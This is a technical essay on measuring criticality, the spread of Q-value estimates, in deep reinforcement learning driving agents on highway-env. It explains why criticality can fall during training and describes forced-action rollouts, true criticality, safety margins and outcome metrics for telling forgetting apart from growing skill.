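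The 2020 analysis tracked criticality during training, but it could not have revealed unlearning. Even so, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues seem to have been the first to plot the variance itself at successive checkpoints on a fixed set of hand-made scenes.

A more recent paper, *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026), measures a similar quantity to compare two algorithms. Each time a DQN's target network is updated, the paper takes a random sample of states from the replay buffer and divides the average difference between the best and second-best Q-values by the magnitude of the average Q-value. It then averages the results over all of training and all seeds. These results tell us little about whether agents unlearn particular dangers, because the averaging would hide a rise followed by a fall and the sampled states change from one measurement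 to the next.

### Replications and code

No independent replication of the 2025 study, or follow-up with new EC-plots, seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest later work shares an author with it. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN on the same highway for 6,000 episodes and tested it with small, deliberately harmful changes to its observations. The mean collision rate over 100 test episodes was 0.03 without these changes and 0.50 with them. Filtering the observations in three ways and averaging the results lowered the rate to 0.09.

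These figures show that an agent can drive well in ordinary traffic and still be easy to make crash. A low criticality score is supposed to reveal this kind of weakness, but Mohan and colleagues didn't compute criticality, so their results can't show whether the score would have done so.

In the group's later paper, the observation was a table of five rows and five columns, which is highway-env's default size. The earlier study may have used the default too, in which case the cars at the back of scenario 4 may have been missing from the table. But the later paper also reports a mean reward of 30.63 with a standard deviation of 20.99 on the highway without interference. Under the default settings, an episode's reward lies between 0 and 40, so the standard deviation around that mean can't be above 17. Either the group changed the reward or the episode length, or the results table contains an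 error, so it would be risky to assume that the 2025 study used every default.

The 2025 paper gives a GitHub address for its code. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiments exactly would have to start there, because the paper omits too many of the settings.

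## Why criticality falls while reward holds up

In the 2025 highway experiment, criticality under the fixed schedule fell while reward was still improving. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues call this unlearning. But criticality can fall for several reasons, and some of them don't involve the agent losing anything it had learned.

In a simple example, the agent's car is closing on a slower one, and the agent can only brake now or idle for a second. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the value of braking first and the value of idling second. In every row, the variance of the estimates falls from 16 to 0.25.

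| Explanation | Estimated values | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Growing skill | (10, 2) → (10, 9) | (10, 2) → (10, 9) |
| Forgetting | (10, 2) → (10, 9) | (10, 2) throughout |
| Worse driving after the scene | (10, 2) → (3, 2) | (10, 2) → (3, 2) |
| Smaller reward scale | (10, 2) → (1.25, 0.25) | (10, 2) → (1.25, 0.25) |
| Fading estimation error | (13, 5) → (10, 9) | (10, 9) throughout |

Braking always has the higher estimate, so the agent brakes at both checkpoints. A tester who looked only at its first action would see no difference between them.

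### Growing skill

Q-values change as the agent's later driving improves. At first, the agent crashes almost at once whether it brakes or idles, so both actions are worth 1 and the variance is 0. It then learns to brake and follow the slower car, which makes braking worth 10. Idling is worth only 2 because the agent still can't recover after reacting late, so the variance rises to 16. Finally, it learns to swerve into the next lane when it is too late to brake. Idling is now worth 9, and the variance falls to 0.25.

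The estimates were correct at every stage. Growing skill first raised criticality, as in Spielberg and Azaria's basketball example, and then lowered it. *Forgetting is Everywhere* explicitly excludes such cases from its definition of forgetting, because a learner that changes its beliefs for a good reason has not lost information.

A lower exploration rate doesn't produce this effect by itself. The training target in a DQN uses the highest value estimate in the next state, so the values don't account for random actions the agent might take later. The true values change only if the policy itself improves.

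Growing skill also cannot explain some falls in criticality. Suppose the search through the simulator showed that one of the five actions ends in a crash whatever the agent does next. More skill cannot raise that action's value. If its value is D below that of the best action, the variance of accurate estimates is at least 0.1 D², and it equals 0.1 D² when the other three values are exactly halfway between. In the earlier example, braking has a value of 19 and a crash 0.2, so the minimum is about 35. If braking still has a value of 19, a fall to near zero must have another cause.

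A large fall in the maze gap can't be due to growing skill either. Growing skill remains a possible explanation for the highway, because the 2025 paper doesn't report which first actions were impossible to recover from.

The replay buffer can also help show whether a rise in the estimated value of idling is justified. If the buffer holds an example in which the car idled in a similar scene and did not crash at once, the training target for idling includes the value of the next state. That value rises as the agent learns to recover, so even an old example can teach the network that idling has become less dangerous. If every stored example of idling in such scenes ended in an immediate crash, all the targets are low, and a rise in the estimate is an error.

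The true gap can also shrink because the agent drives worse. If it still brakes correctly but now crashes a few seconds later, braking might be worth only 3. Average reward would barely change if these later crashes happened only after rare scenes like this one. This case is easy to recognise in a plot of the separate Q-values, because the estimate for the good action falls while the estimate for the bad action stays the same.

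### Forgetting

If forgetting is the cause, the true values stay at (10, 2) while the estimate for idling drifts up to 9. The criticality curve and the plots of the separate Q-values are identical to those for growing skill. The two explanations differ only in what would happen if the car idled, which rollouts can measure.

Forgetting can start when bad actions become rare in the training data. Suppose four of the five actions are bad in one decision out of a hundred. While every action is random, the agent takes one of these bad actions about once in 125 steps. At ε = 0.01, a competent agent does so about once in 12,500 steps, so a buffer of 10,000 steps would contain no such mistake about 45 per cent of the time.

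Lack of data alone wouldn't change an estimate. It changes because the same weights in the network produce the values for all situations. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, write down the side effect of a single training step. If the network corrects its output for situation x′, and training minimises the squared error, then its output for another situation x changes by approximately

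2α · (target − estimate at x′) · g(x)·g(x′).

Here α is the learning rate, and g(x) is the gradient, a list of how strongly the output for x responds to each weight. If the product g(x)·g(x′) is zero, the correction doesn't change the output for x. In conventional networks, the product can be far from zero even for situations that have little in common. Lan and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that had learned a sine curve. When they retrained it to change the output at a single point from −1 to −1.5, the whole curve moved.

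*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls such changes *churn*. They occur after each small batch of training examples, in situations not in the batch.

Churn can add up. If 1 per cent of each correction carries over to the estimate for idling in the dangerous scene, a thousand upward corrections of one point each raise that estimate by 10 points. A thousand one-point corrections in random directions would mostly cancel, typically moving it by only about 0.3 points. But while an agent is improving, the values in ordinary traffic are rising, so many of the corrections are upward.

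The estimate for braking drifts too, but the agent keeps braking in such scenes, and the new experience corrects that estimate. The estimate for idling isn't corrected until it exceeds the one for braking. Then the agent idles, crashes and learns again that idling is bad. Forgetting has no effect on reward until that crash.

### Agents that repeat old catastrophes

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues described this cycle in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first released in 2016). They built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, in which a player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player can step left or right, earns more reward higher up, and falls off at either end. A good policy only needs to step right below a single threshold and left above it.

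A DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it collapsed to a policy of always moving right and walked off the edge. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward. Moving right is better over most of the hill, and an agent that stays away from the edge gathers little evidence that this stops being true there. They see the same danger for a vehicle that earns more reward for driving faster, as a car in highway-env does.

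In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN's failures settled at a constant rate instead of stopping. Lipton and colleagues argue that large penalties don't prevent this because the network stops discouraging a catastrophe once examples of it have left the buffer. They expect forgetting even if the agent trains on all its past experience, since catastrophes make up a shrinking share of it.

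This dilution matters more the longer an agent trains. If an agent has 100 relevant crashes in its first 5,000 steps and none afterwards, they make up 2 per cent of its experience at that point and 0.2 per cent after 50,000 steps. The smaller share is still not negligible, so the argument is weaker for a short highway run with a buffer that keeps every step than for an agent that trains for millions of steps.

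Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling the catastrophic states more often, but the DQN did no better, which suggests that missing data isn't the whole cause. They conclude that the agent also has to learn about the danger several steps before the catastrophe, and their remedy does this with a separate network that predicts danger. An example of the last step before a crash corrects only the last action, when it may be too late. A hand-made scene often opens a few seconds earlier, and the values of its opening state depend on a chain of later estimates.

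Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in *Trial without Error* and directly tested whether continued learning was responsible. Their agent played Pong, and they counted it as a catastrophe if its paddle went close to the bottom of the screen. A human, and later a program trained to imitate the human, blocked every move into that zone and penalized the agent for trying. A second agent received the penalty but was not blocked. It never quite stopped entering the zone, even though the penalty was larger than anything it could earn in a game.

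To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the trained agent still tried blocked actions. They switched learning on or off, and had the agent either sample actions from its policy or always take the most probable one.

| Learning | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| On | Random, according to the policy | 0.012 ± 0.004 |
| On | Always the most probable | 0.079 ± 0.017 |
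| Off | Random, according to the policy | 0.003 ± 0.001 |
| Off | Always the most probable | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not lower the rate while the agent was still learning. The rate fell only when learning stopped. While learning continued, the probability of the catastrophic action kept moving between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3, long after the agent had mastered the game.

The rate was highest for the agent that learned without random choices. One possible reason is that an agent with some randomness tries the bad action while its probability is still moderate, and the penalty lowers that probability again before the action becomes the most likely choice. That would support the idea that a little exploration preserves knowledge of danger, though Saunders and colleagues didn't test it.

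The experiment is limited evidence about criticality. The agent used A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy directly and has neither Q-values nor a replay buffer. The result with learning off also depends on when learning stopped. If the researchers had frozen the network when the probability was 0.3, the agent would presumably have kept trying.

### Newer evidence on forgetting

In both of those papers, the evidence of forgetting was that an agent returned to a catastrophe it had learned to avoid. More recent work has done more to separate the data's contribution to forgetting from the network's, and has shown that forgetting can occur without a visible failure.

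Lan and colleagues trained DQNs on four small tasks with replay buffers of 32 to 10,000 steps, choosing the best learning rate for each setting. Performance dropped considerably as the buffer shrank in conventional networks, but stayed high in networks with a different activation function (the simple formula each unit applies to its input). The new function makes a correction in one situation less likely to affect others, so the result supports interference inside the network as a cause of the drop.

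They also cite their own earlier work, in which a large buffer mostly masked forgetting within a single task. The masking may be incomplete, because the new function improved average scores on ten Atari games even with a buffer of a million steps. But the function might have helped for other reasons, such as faster learning.

The effect of the buffer is easiest to see in an experiment in highway-env's parking lot. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents on four kinds of parking space in turn, for 500,000 steps each. Two of the three algorithms became much worse at the first kind as soon as training moved to the second. The third, SAC, which learns Q-values and has a replay buffer, stayed good at the first kind until about step 1.25 million.

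Its buffer held a million steps, so examples of the original task began to drop out at step 1 million. At step 1.25 million they still made up a quarter of the buffer. Performance therefore began to slip well before the last of them were gone. When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks at random, so that each supplied about a quarter of the episodes, the agents learned all four about as well as each one separately. But the tasks that came in sequence changed abruptly, while a highway agent's experience changes gradually as it improves. Dangerous mistakes also make up far less than a quarter of its data, even early on.

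*Forgetting is Everywhere* reports that intermediate-sized replay buffers gave the least forgetting and the best performance in Cart-Pole, because very large buffers bring back outdated experience. The paper measures forgetting by how inconsistent a network's predictions become when it trains on data that should teach it nothing new. In the paper's DQN, this inconsistency rose early in training, while the agent was learning fastest, and then declined.

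That seems to conflict with a loss of criticality late in training. But the measurement relies on short runs in which copies of the agent interact with Cart-Pole for 40 steps, so it would probably miss a change in a dangerous situation that the copies rarely reached. The paper also makes the general point that a learner can lose relevant knowledge without an immediate change in performance.

Forgetting may also come and go. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) trains DQN agents on tasks that return in several cycles, because repetition can amplify forgetting or reveal a resistance to it that a single cycle would hide. In a highway agent, recurring forgetting would appear as a criticality curve that falls, recovers after a few crashes and falls again. Averaging over runs would tend to hide that pattern.

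### Changes of scale and estimation errors

If the training software divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, the scale of the Q-values changes during training. Dividing every reward by eight turns Q-values of (10, 2) into (1.25, 0.25) and cuts their variance by a factor of 64, even without any forgetting by the agent.

The best check is the log of the reward scale. If the rewards are fixed, the tester can compare the network's value estimates with the discounted rewards that the agent collects in ordinary test drives, allowing for drives that the time limit cuts short. If the estimates shrink while the collected rewards stay the same, the estimates have become too low overall.

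*Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* defines a relative action gap, which is the gap between the top two action values divided by the average value. This measure stays the same when all values are multiplied by the same factor, but it changes when they all rise by the same amount. For action values of (10, 2) it is 8 / 6, or about 1.3, while for (20, 12) it is 8 / 16, or 0.5. A tester could therefore mistake a general rise in value estimates for a loss of criticality.

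Estimation error can make criticality fall even if rewards never change. In the last row of the opening table, braking and idling were always worth 10 and 9. The early estimates exaggerated the difference and the later ones are correct, so the fall in criticality reflects better estimates. If the errors are random, averaging each action's Q-value over many runs before computing criticality should remove most of the early peak. If the peak survives, random error is an unlikely explanation, but all the runs may still share a systematic error.

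Q-learning has a well-known error of that kind. As *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains, the training target uses the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If five actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 1.16 above the true value. Training passes this excess back to the estimate for the preceding action, and from there to earlier ones.

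A crash has no next state, so its target contains no such excess. Overestimation can therefore inflate the value of the safe action but not the fatal one, which widens the gap between them. With true values of (10, 2), estimates of (16, 2) give a variance of 49. If the overestimation later disappears, the variance falls to 16 while the ranking stays the same and the estimates become more accurate. Double DQN, a common variant that uses one network to choose the best next action and another to evaluate it, only partly removes the bias. The 2025 study used standard DQN, which lacks this correction.

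### Curves that never rise or never fall

A curve that stays near zero throughout training may mean that the agent never learned to survive the scene. If it soon crashes no matter what it does first, the true values are still (1, 1), and the low score is correct. A test drive from the scene would show whether this is the case.

If the agent survives, it may lack experience of the bad actions. A driver that always keeps 50 metres behind the car ahead will hardly ever be 15 metres away at high speed, so its estimates for that scene come from other situations. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a similar problem in Four Rooms, a small maze. An agent trained with PPO, another method that learns a policy directly, changed its route because of early errors in its value estimates. It then avoided the regions where it could have gathered the data to correct them. Counting the agent's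 visits to such scenes distinguishes this case from missing information in the observation, where the agent has been in such scenes often but the dangerous car never appeared in its input.

A criticality curve that stays high is reassuring only if the value estimates are right. Persistent noise keeps the variance high, and so does overestimation of the safe actions. The tester can check for noise by scoring harmless scenes, in which every action is about equally good. If these scenes also score high, much of the criticality in the dangerous scenes may be noise. This test can't detect an overestimate that affects all actions in a harmless scene equally, so the tester has to check for overestimation by comparing the estimates with the collected rewards.

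The variance also doesn't depend on which action has which value. Estimates of (10, 2) and (2, 10) both give 16, but an agent with the second set idles into the car ahead. The tester should therefore add a second curve to each criticality plot, showing the share of runs in which the highest-rated action is safe according to the search. If this share is low while criticality is high, the agents strongly prefer the wrong action.

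Such a preference shouldn't last long if the agent meets similar scenes in training, because each crash lowers the estimate. If it does last, the scene probably differs from the training traffic, for example by including a scripted follower that never brakes.

### Does an agent need to know about actions it avoids?

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues want a trustworthy agent to stay aware of the consequences of wrong actions. An obvious objection is that a car whose first choice is always safe never has to face those consequences. Some agents, including the one that played Pong, have no estimates for individual actions.

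The reply is sound under three conditions, any of which can fail: the network has stopped learning, the tester has checked the network's choice in that scene, and the car can carry out that choice.

Further training is the clearest case, since any update can change the order of the estimates. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) points out that even unbiased noise can make an agent pick the worse action when the gap between actions is small. Suppose training shifts each estimate by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 2. Idling then overtakes braking in about 0.2 per cent of cases if the estimates start at (10, 2), and in 36 per cent if they start at (10, 9).

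How much this matters depends on why the gap was small. If the gap shrank because the agent became more skilled, the wrong choice loses 1 point, since the agent can recover, but if it shrank because of forgetting, the loss is 8 points, since the true value of idling is still 2. An agent that keeps learning in a real car therefore needs accurate estimates for the actions it avoids, or some other protection against starting to choose them again.

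Disturbances to the observation can have the same effect on a network that no longer learns, and the highway agent that Mohan and colleagues tested crashed far more often under them. A narrow gap doesn't prove that an agent has this weakness, because it also matters how much the estimates change with the input. A gap of 1 is wide enough if a disturbance moves the estimates by 0.1, but even a gap of 8 is too narrow if they move by 10.

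Sometimes the car can't carry out its first choice. In one version of the scheme by Saunders and colleagues, an agent whose action is blocked has to choose again. Suppose braking is worth 19, moving left 12 and idling 0.2, but the network's estimates are 19, 18.5 and 18.7. The agent brakes as long as it can. If ice or a fault rules out braking, it idles and crashes, although moving left would have been much better. High criticality wouldn't guarantee the right second choice. If the estimates were 19, 0.2 and 12, their variance would be large, but the agent would still idle.

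If something forces the car to take a bad action, the agent's ability to recognize that action as bad no longer helps. The agent then has to act well in the next state, which it may rarely have visited. An agent whose criticality fell because it learned to recover does better here than one that still rates the mistake as disastrous and cannot recover from it.

Accurate criticality estimates also matter when other systems rely on them. Suppose a monitor signals a human to take over whenever estimated criticality is high. An agent that no longer predicts the results of idling accurately may still brake correctly every time, but its criticality estimates would be too low to trigger the signal in scenes where the human should be ready.

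## Checking the curve against what the car does

Criticality can fall in the same way whether the policy is forgetting or becoming more skilled. To find out which occurred, the tester has the car take each action in the simulator and records what happens.

### Forcing each action once

```
for each variant v of the scene:
    build v and save the complete simulator state
    for each of the five actions a:
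        restore the saved state
        take action a once
        let the checkpoint drive on, always taking its highest-rated action
        record the discounted return and whether the car crashed

for each action a:
    average the returns and count the crashes
```

The average return after a forced action directly measures that action's Q-value. The car has to drive without random exploration after the forced action, because a DQN's estimates also leave exploration out.

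Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, used forced actions in the same highway simulator to help people understand what an agent prefers. At each step of a drive, their program saved the state, forced the agent's second-best action, let the agent drive on for seven steps and restored the state. They ranked the moments' importance by comparing the agent's value estimates for the state it reached after the forced action and the state it reached without it.

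A tester who doubts the estimates should force all five actions, because the agent's second-best action comes from the ranking under test. She should also add up the rewards the car actually collects, since the agent's estimate of the final state may contain the same errors as its estimate of the first.

Repeating a drive is useful only if something changes between repeats. *ACTER* (2024), a method for explaining an agent's failures, treats the other vehicles as the source of chance in highway driving. But an exact copy of the simulator includes its random-number generator, so the other vehicles will behave identically in all twenty repeats and the result will be the same. The tester therefore needs twenty variants with slightly different gaps and speeds. She should test all five actions on the same variants, so that none gets an easier set, and average the network's estimates over those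 variants too.

The table shows an invented result for the scene in which the car will crash within a second unless it brakes. Each drive can last up to thirty seconds.

| First action | Network's estimate | Average return over 20 variants | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane left | 18.1 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Idle | 18.4 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Lane right | 18.3 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Faster | 18.2 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Slower | 19.0 | 18.2 | 1 |

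The variance is 0.10 for the estimates and about 52 for the measured returns. The network still picks the right action, but its estimates for the other four actions are each wrong by about 18 points.

The spread and order of the values are more informative than their overall level, which is often too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) compared the value estimates of trained Atari agents with the discounted rewards the agents then collected. The DQN estimates were consistently higher than those rewards, by a wide margin in some games.

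### Reading the two spreads together

The tester compares the estimated spread with the measured one and checks whether the preferred action is safe when the agent keeps driving after taking it.

| Estimated spread | Measured spread | Preferred action is safe | Preferred action ends in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The agent separates good actions from bad ones | The agent strongly prefers a wrong action |
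| Low | High | Forgetting, or a danger the agent never learned, with no effect on its driving yet | The same gap in knowledge, now causing crashes |
| High | Low | Estimation error: the agent can recover from any first action | Estimation error: the agent crashes whatever it does first |
| Low | Low | Growing skill: the agent can recover from any first action | The agent can't survive the scene, so its first action hardly matters |

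To decide what counts as high, she can run the same check on a few harmless scenes and require a spread well above theirs. Noise also raises the measured spread. If the returns for one action have a standard deviation of s over n variants, and the errors are independent, the measured variance is too high by about 0.8 s²/n. With s = 5 and n = 20, that is 1 point, negligible next to 52.

The invented result belongs in the second row. The tester also needs an earlier checkpoint with both spreads high to call it forgetting. Without one, the tester can't rule out that the network never learned what the other four actions lead to.

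When both spreads are low, the crash counts matter most. If the agent survives after all five actions, the scene is no longer critical for it. If it crashes after all five, the tester can rerun the same saved states with the checkpoint from the peak of the curve. If that checkpoint survives after braking and the later one doesn't, the agent has become worse at driving after the first action.

With four scenes and 20 variants each, the check takes 400 drives per checkpoint, or up to 12,000 decisions if each drive lasts thirty seconds. Checking all 100 checkpoints of a run could therefore take as many decisions as 24 training runs of 50,000 steps each. Checking the peak, the final checkpoint and a few in between is enough. For the fixed-schedule agents of Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues, driving with the checkpoints from about episodes 900 and 2,000 would probably show whether the agents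 had forgotten anything.

### True criticality

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, expressed true criticality as the difference between two expected rewards:

c(t, n; π) = E[R | π] − E[R | π′(t, n)]

R is the total discounted reward from step t onwards, and π is the agent's policy. The policy π′(t, n) matches π except at the n steps from t to t + n − 1, where it picks each action with equal probability.

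For n = 1, this is the true Q-value of the agent's preferred action minus the average of all the true Q-values, so the tester can compute it from the forced-action drives. In the invented result, it is 18.2 − 3.8 = 14.4. The same calculation on the network's estimates gives 19.0 − 18.4 = 0.6.

If the network preferred idling, true criticality would be 0.2 − 3.8 = −3.6, and the car would do better on average with a random action. In their longer paper, Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that true criticality is low when the policy itself is bad. A low value therefore suggests that a scene is harmless only when the preferred action is also safe.

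With five actions, there are 25 possible sequences for n = 2 and 390,625 for n = 8. Grushin and colleagues therefore estimate the loss from a sample:

1. Run the agent to step t and save the state.
2. Let it continue under its own policy for h steps and record the discounted reward.
3. Restore the state, take n random actions, and let the policy finish the h steps. Repeat this N times with new random actions.
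4. Subtract the average reward in step 3 from the reward in step 2.

If the environment is also random, step 2 needs N repeats too. In their experiments, n was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. On the highway, where each decision lasts a second, 1, 2 and 4 make more sense, because eight seconds of random lane changes could endanger a car almost anywhere.

Each estimate came from at least ten trials, which continued until the 95 per cent margin of error, t · s / √N, fell to 0.2. This target is in units of reward, so it needs adjusting for each environment. If highway returns have a standard deviation of 8, a margin of 0.2 takes about 6,100 trials and a margin of 2 takes about 64.

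The stopping rule can also miss rare crashes. If random actions cause a crash in 5 per cent of trials, the first ten trials will contain no crash 60 per cent of the time. Their returns may then be so similar that the procedure stops immediately and gives a true criticality near zero. Requiring at least 60 trials would reduce the chance of seeing no crash to about 5 per cent.

The *horizon* h is the number of steps over which the procedure adds up rewards. If the two policies differ by the same average amount at every step, the share of the total difference that lies beyond the horizon is γʰ. To keep this share below ε,

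h = ⌈ln ε / ln γ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a discount of 0.99, an error of 5 per cent requires 299 steps. Grushin and colleagues chose 1 per cent, which requires 459.

A default highway episode lasts 40 steps. Whether the tester needs a longer run depends on how the training software handled the time limit. By default, Stable-Baselines3 treats a drive cut off by the time limit as if it could have continued, so the network learns values that include rewards after the limit. Braking and then following at 20 metres per second is then worth 0.73 / (1 − 0.99), or about 73, instead of 19. To measure these values, the tester has to remove the time limit and run 299 steps. Thirty steps would capture only 26 per cent of the difference between surviving and crashing. The seven steps that Amitai and colleagues used would capture 7 per cent, although they are often enough to show whether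 the car crashes.

### How well cheap measures tracked it

Grushin and colleagues compared true criticality with proxies that take less computation in two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. For each game, they trained one agent with APE-X, which learns Q-values as a DQN does, and another with A3C. The proxy was the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values for APE-X, and between the highest and lowest log-probabilities for A3C. For each agent and game they sampled 1,000 moments, choosing half at random and spreading the rest over the proxy's range so that rare high scores were well represented.

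The low-compute measure tracked true criticality only loosely. The A3C agent played Pong almost perfectly, winning by more than 20 points on average out of a possible 21, yet its network's estimates of importance seemed too low for some situations with middling scores.

The easily computed measure is only loosely related to true criticality, so Grushin and colleagues convert it into a *safety margin*. This is the largest number of random actions the agent can take with at most a 5 per cent chance that the expected loss of reward exceeds a chosen tolerance. They find the 95th percentile of true criticality for each value of the measure and use it to look up the margin. True criticality exceeded that percentile between 0 and 7 per cent of the time on moments set aside for testing, close to the intended 5 per cent.

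In Beamrider, they checked whether margins shrank just before the agent lost its ship. The table gives the average margins, measured in random actions, for a tolerance of 0.5.

| Moment | APE-X | A3C |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all steps | 0.97 | 3.09 |
| Four steps before the loss | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Two steps before the loss | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One step before the loss | 0.00 | 0.53 |

For A3C, 47 per cent of losses came when the safety margin was in its lowest 5 per cent. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5 per cent of decisions could prevent roughly half of the agent's errors. For APE-X the share was only 22 per cent, which is more than four times the share expected by chance but still leaves out most of the losses. A highway DQN resembles APE-X more than A3C, so 22 per cent is the better guide. Both shares refer to the last step before the loss, when a supervisor would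 have little time to act.

A safety margin is also a poor detector of forgetting because its lookup table depends on the relationship between the easily computed measure and true criticality in one finished network. If later training lowers that measure while the danger stays the same, the old table gives margins that are too generous. The tester would have to rebuild the table for each checkpoint, and Grushin and colleagues needed about a week on one computer to collect the data for four agents.

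No published driving experiment seems to have compared an agent's Q-value spread with true criticality. The closest experiments predict crashes. *SMARLA* (2023) monitors an agent as it drives and predicts whether the episode will end in a safety violation. Its tests included a highway agent and used 1,000 random episodes, labelled safe or unsafe by outcome. *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) trained a network to estimate the probability of a collision within various time periods. It collected 744 collisions in the CARLA simulator, in town traffic with 30 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians.

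Both predict whether the car will crash rather than how much its choice of action matters, so they could supplement a criticality curve but can't confirm it.

### Driving outcomes at each checkpoint

The tester should also let every checkpoint drive from every scene without forcing any action, and plot the results on the same horizontal axis as criticality. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) shows why testing only the last checkpoint isn't enough. It tracked how fully networks satisfied a set of written safety rules during training, with five runs per task. For a robot learning to navigate without a map, the networks satisfied the rules less fully after many successful rounds of training, even though the success rate suggested that the robot had solved the task. In Cart-Pole, safety and reward followed similar trends.

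Four outcomes cover most of what the tester needs on the highway.

| Outcome | What to record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | Share of variants that end in a crash | Near misses |
| Smallest time to collision | Lowest value in each drive, for cars ahead and behind | Cars that are close but not closing |
| Hardest braking | Largest deceleration of the ego and of the car behind it | Lack of braking when it was needed |
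| Progress | Distance covered in a fixed time, relative to a safe drive found by the search | Risks taken to get ahead |

Two checkpoints may both have a crash rate of zero even though one came much closer to crashing. The smallest time to collision can reveal that difference, but time to collision is infinite whenever the following car is no faster than the one ahead. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) found that this was the case in 51.2 per cent of the car-following moments it analysed. When it simulated the leading car braking suddenly, 14.3 per cent of the moments classed as safe by a time-to-collision threshold of 1.5 seconds ended in a collision.

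The tester can cover this gap by also recording the smallest *headway*, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the ego's own speed. If the ego follows 10 metres behind another car and both travel at 20 metres per second, the time to collision is infinite but the headway is only half a second. She should cap times to collision at, say, 10 seconds before averaging them over variants, because a single infinite value would make the average infinite.

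Peak braking by the ego is less informative in highway-env than in a real car. The default controller sets the acceleration to the difference between target and actual speed, divided by 0.6 seconds. A single "slower" action from 25 to 20 metres per second therefore starts with braking of about 8.3 m/s², whether the car ahead is 10 metres away or 100. The required braking just before the agent reacts is a better sign of how late it reacted. Peak braking by the car behind is still useful for showing when the ego has cut in too closely, because that car's driver model brakes in proportion to the danger.

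Plotting the outcomes separately is better than combining them into one score. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving score that is 80 per cent success rate and 20 per cent relative speed. In heavy traffic with two sets of traffic lights, a rule-based driver scored 0.83 and an agent trained with SAC scored 0.84, although the rule-based driver collided in 3 per cent of drives and the SAC agent in 26 per cent. By the published formula, a car with SAC's success rate of 0.74 couldn't score above 0.79 within the speed limit, so either the agent was speeding or the scores follow some other formula. Readers can notice the problem because the paper also reports the components separately.

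They report success rate, average speed and average absolute acceleration for their two most dangerous scenes, one of which has sudden stops and cut-ins on a motorway. Average acceleration is a reasonable measure of comfort, but a single emergency stop barely changes it over a long drive, so the tester should also record the peak.

### Agents that look safe because they are slow

If a test counts only crashes, an agent that has stopped driving can get the best result, because a stationary car rarely hits anyone. The car may still endanger the traffic behind it. In the CARLA experiments on collision probability, an episode also ended if the car stood still for more than 45 seconds, which at least separates such drives from successful ones.

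*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes how training can push an agent in this direction when it can hit things repeatedly without ending the episode. If penalties are much more frequent than the goal reward, the value estimates may become too pessimistic. Training then lowers the probability of actions that often preceded a penalty, such as accelerating hard.

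A car can also avoid crashes at normal speed without solving the problem in front of it. *Optimizing Trajectories for Highway Driving with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested several agents in a hand-made scene where the agent is surrounded by vehicles driving below its desired speed. The paper's own agent slowed down, moved behind them and crossed to the free left lane. All but one of the other agents stayed in the original gap until the end. A plot of progress would show this difference, but a crash count wouldn't.

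With highway-env's default target speeds, the agent can't stop, but it can settle at the lowest target, 20 metres per second. In the right lane it earns 0.73 per second at that speed, compared with the maximum of 1.0 at 30 metres per second, without ever overtaking. If its crash rate falls during training, the tester should check whether its speed fell at the same time.

Dividing crashes by distance is a simple correction for ordinary test drives. Suppose one agent drives at 30 metres per second and crashes once every 1,000 seconds, while another drives at 20 metres per second and crashes once every 1,200 seconds. The second agent crashes less often per hour but more often per kilometre, since it crashes every 24 kilometres and the first crashes every 30. In the hand-made scenes, where the danger comes from a particular arrangement of cars, plotting crash rate and progress side by side is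 clearer.

*RACER* (2024), a study of fast driving with small robot cars, reports failures alongside lap time and speed, and counts failures above 2 metres per second separately. This separate count is worth copying. Crashes at closing speeds of 1 and 15 metres per second count equally in a crash rate and lose the same reward in highway-env, but would have very different consequences on a road.

### How much a clean record proves

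If the traffic model adds no randomness, a given checkpoint will drive a given scene the same way every time. A pass shows that the car survives that exact arrangement, but the result might be different if the car ahead were half a metre closer.

The tester can learn more by drawing many variants at random from fixed ranges of gaps and speeds. If a share p of all variants within those ranges would end in a crash, the probability of seeing none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time is

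p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n once n is above about 30. This is the upper limit on the crash rate at 95 per cent confidence.

| Variants without a crash | Upper limit on the crash rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
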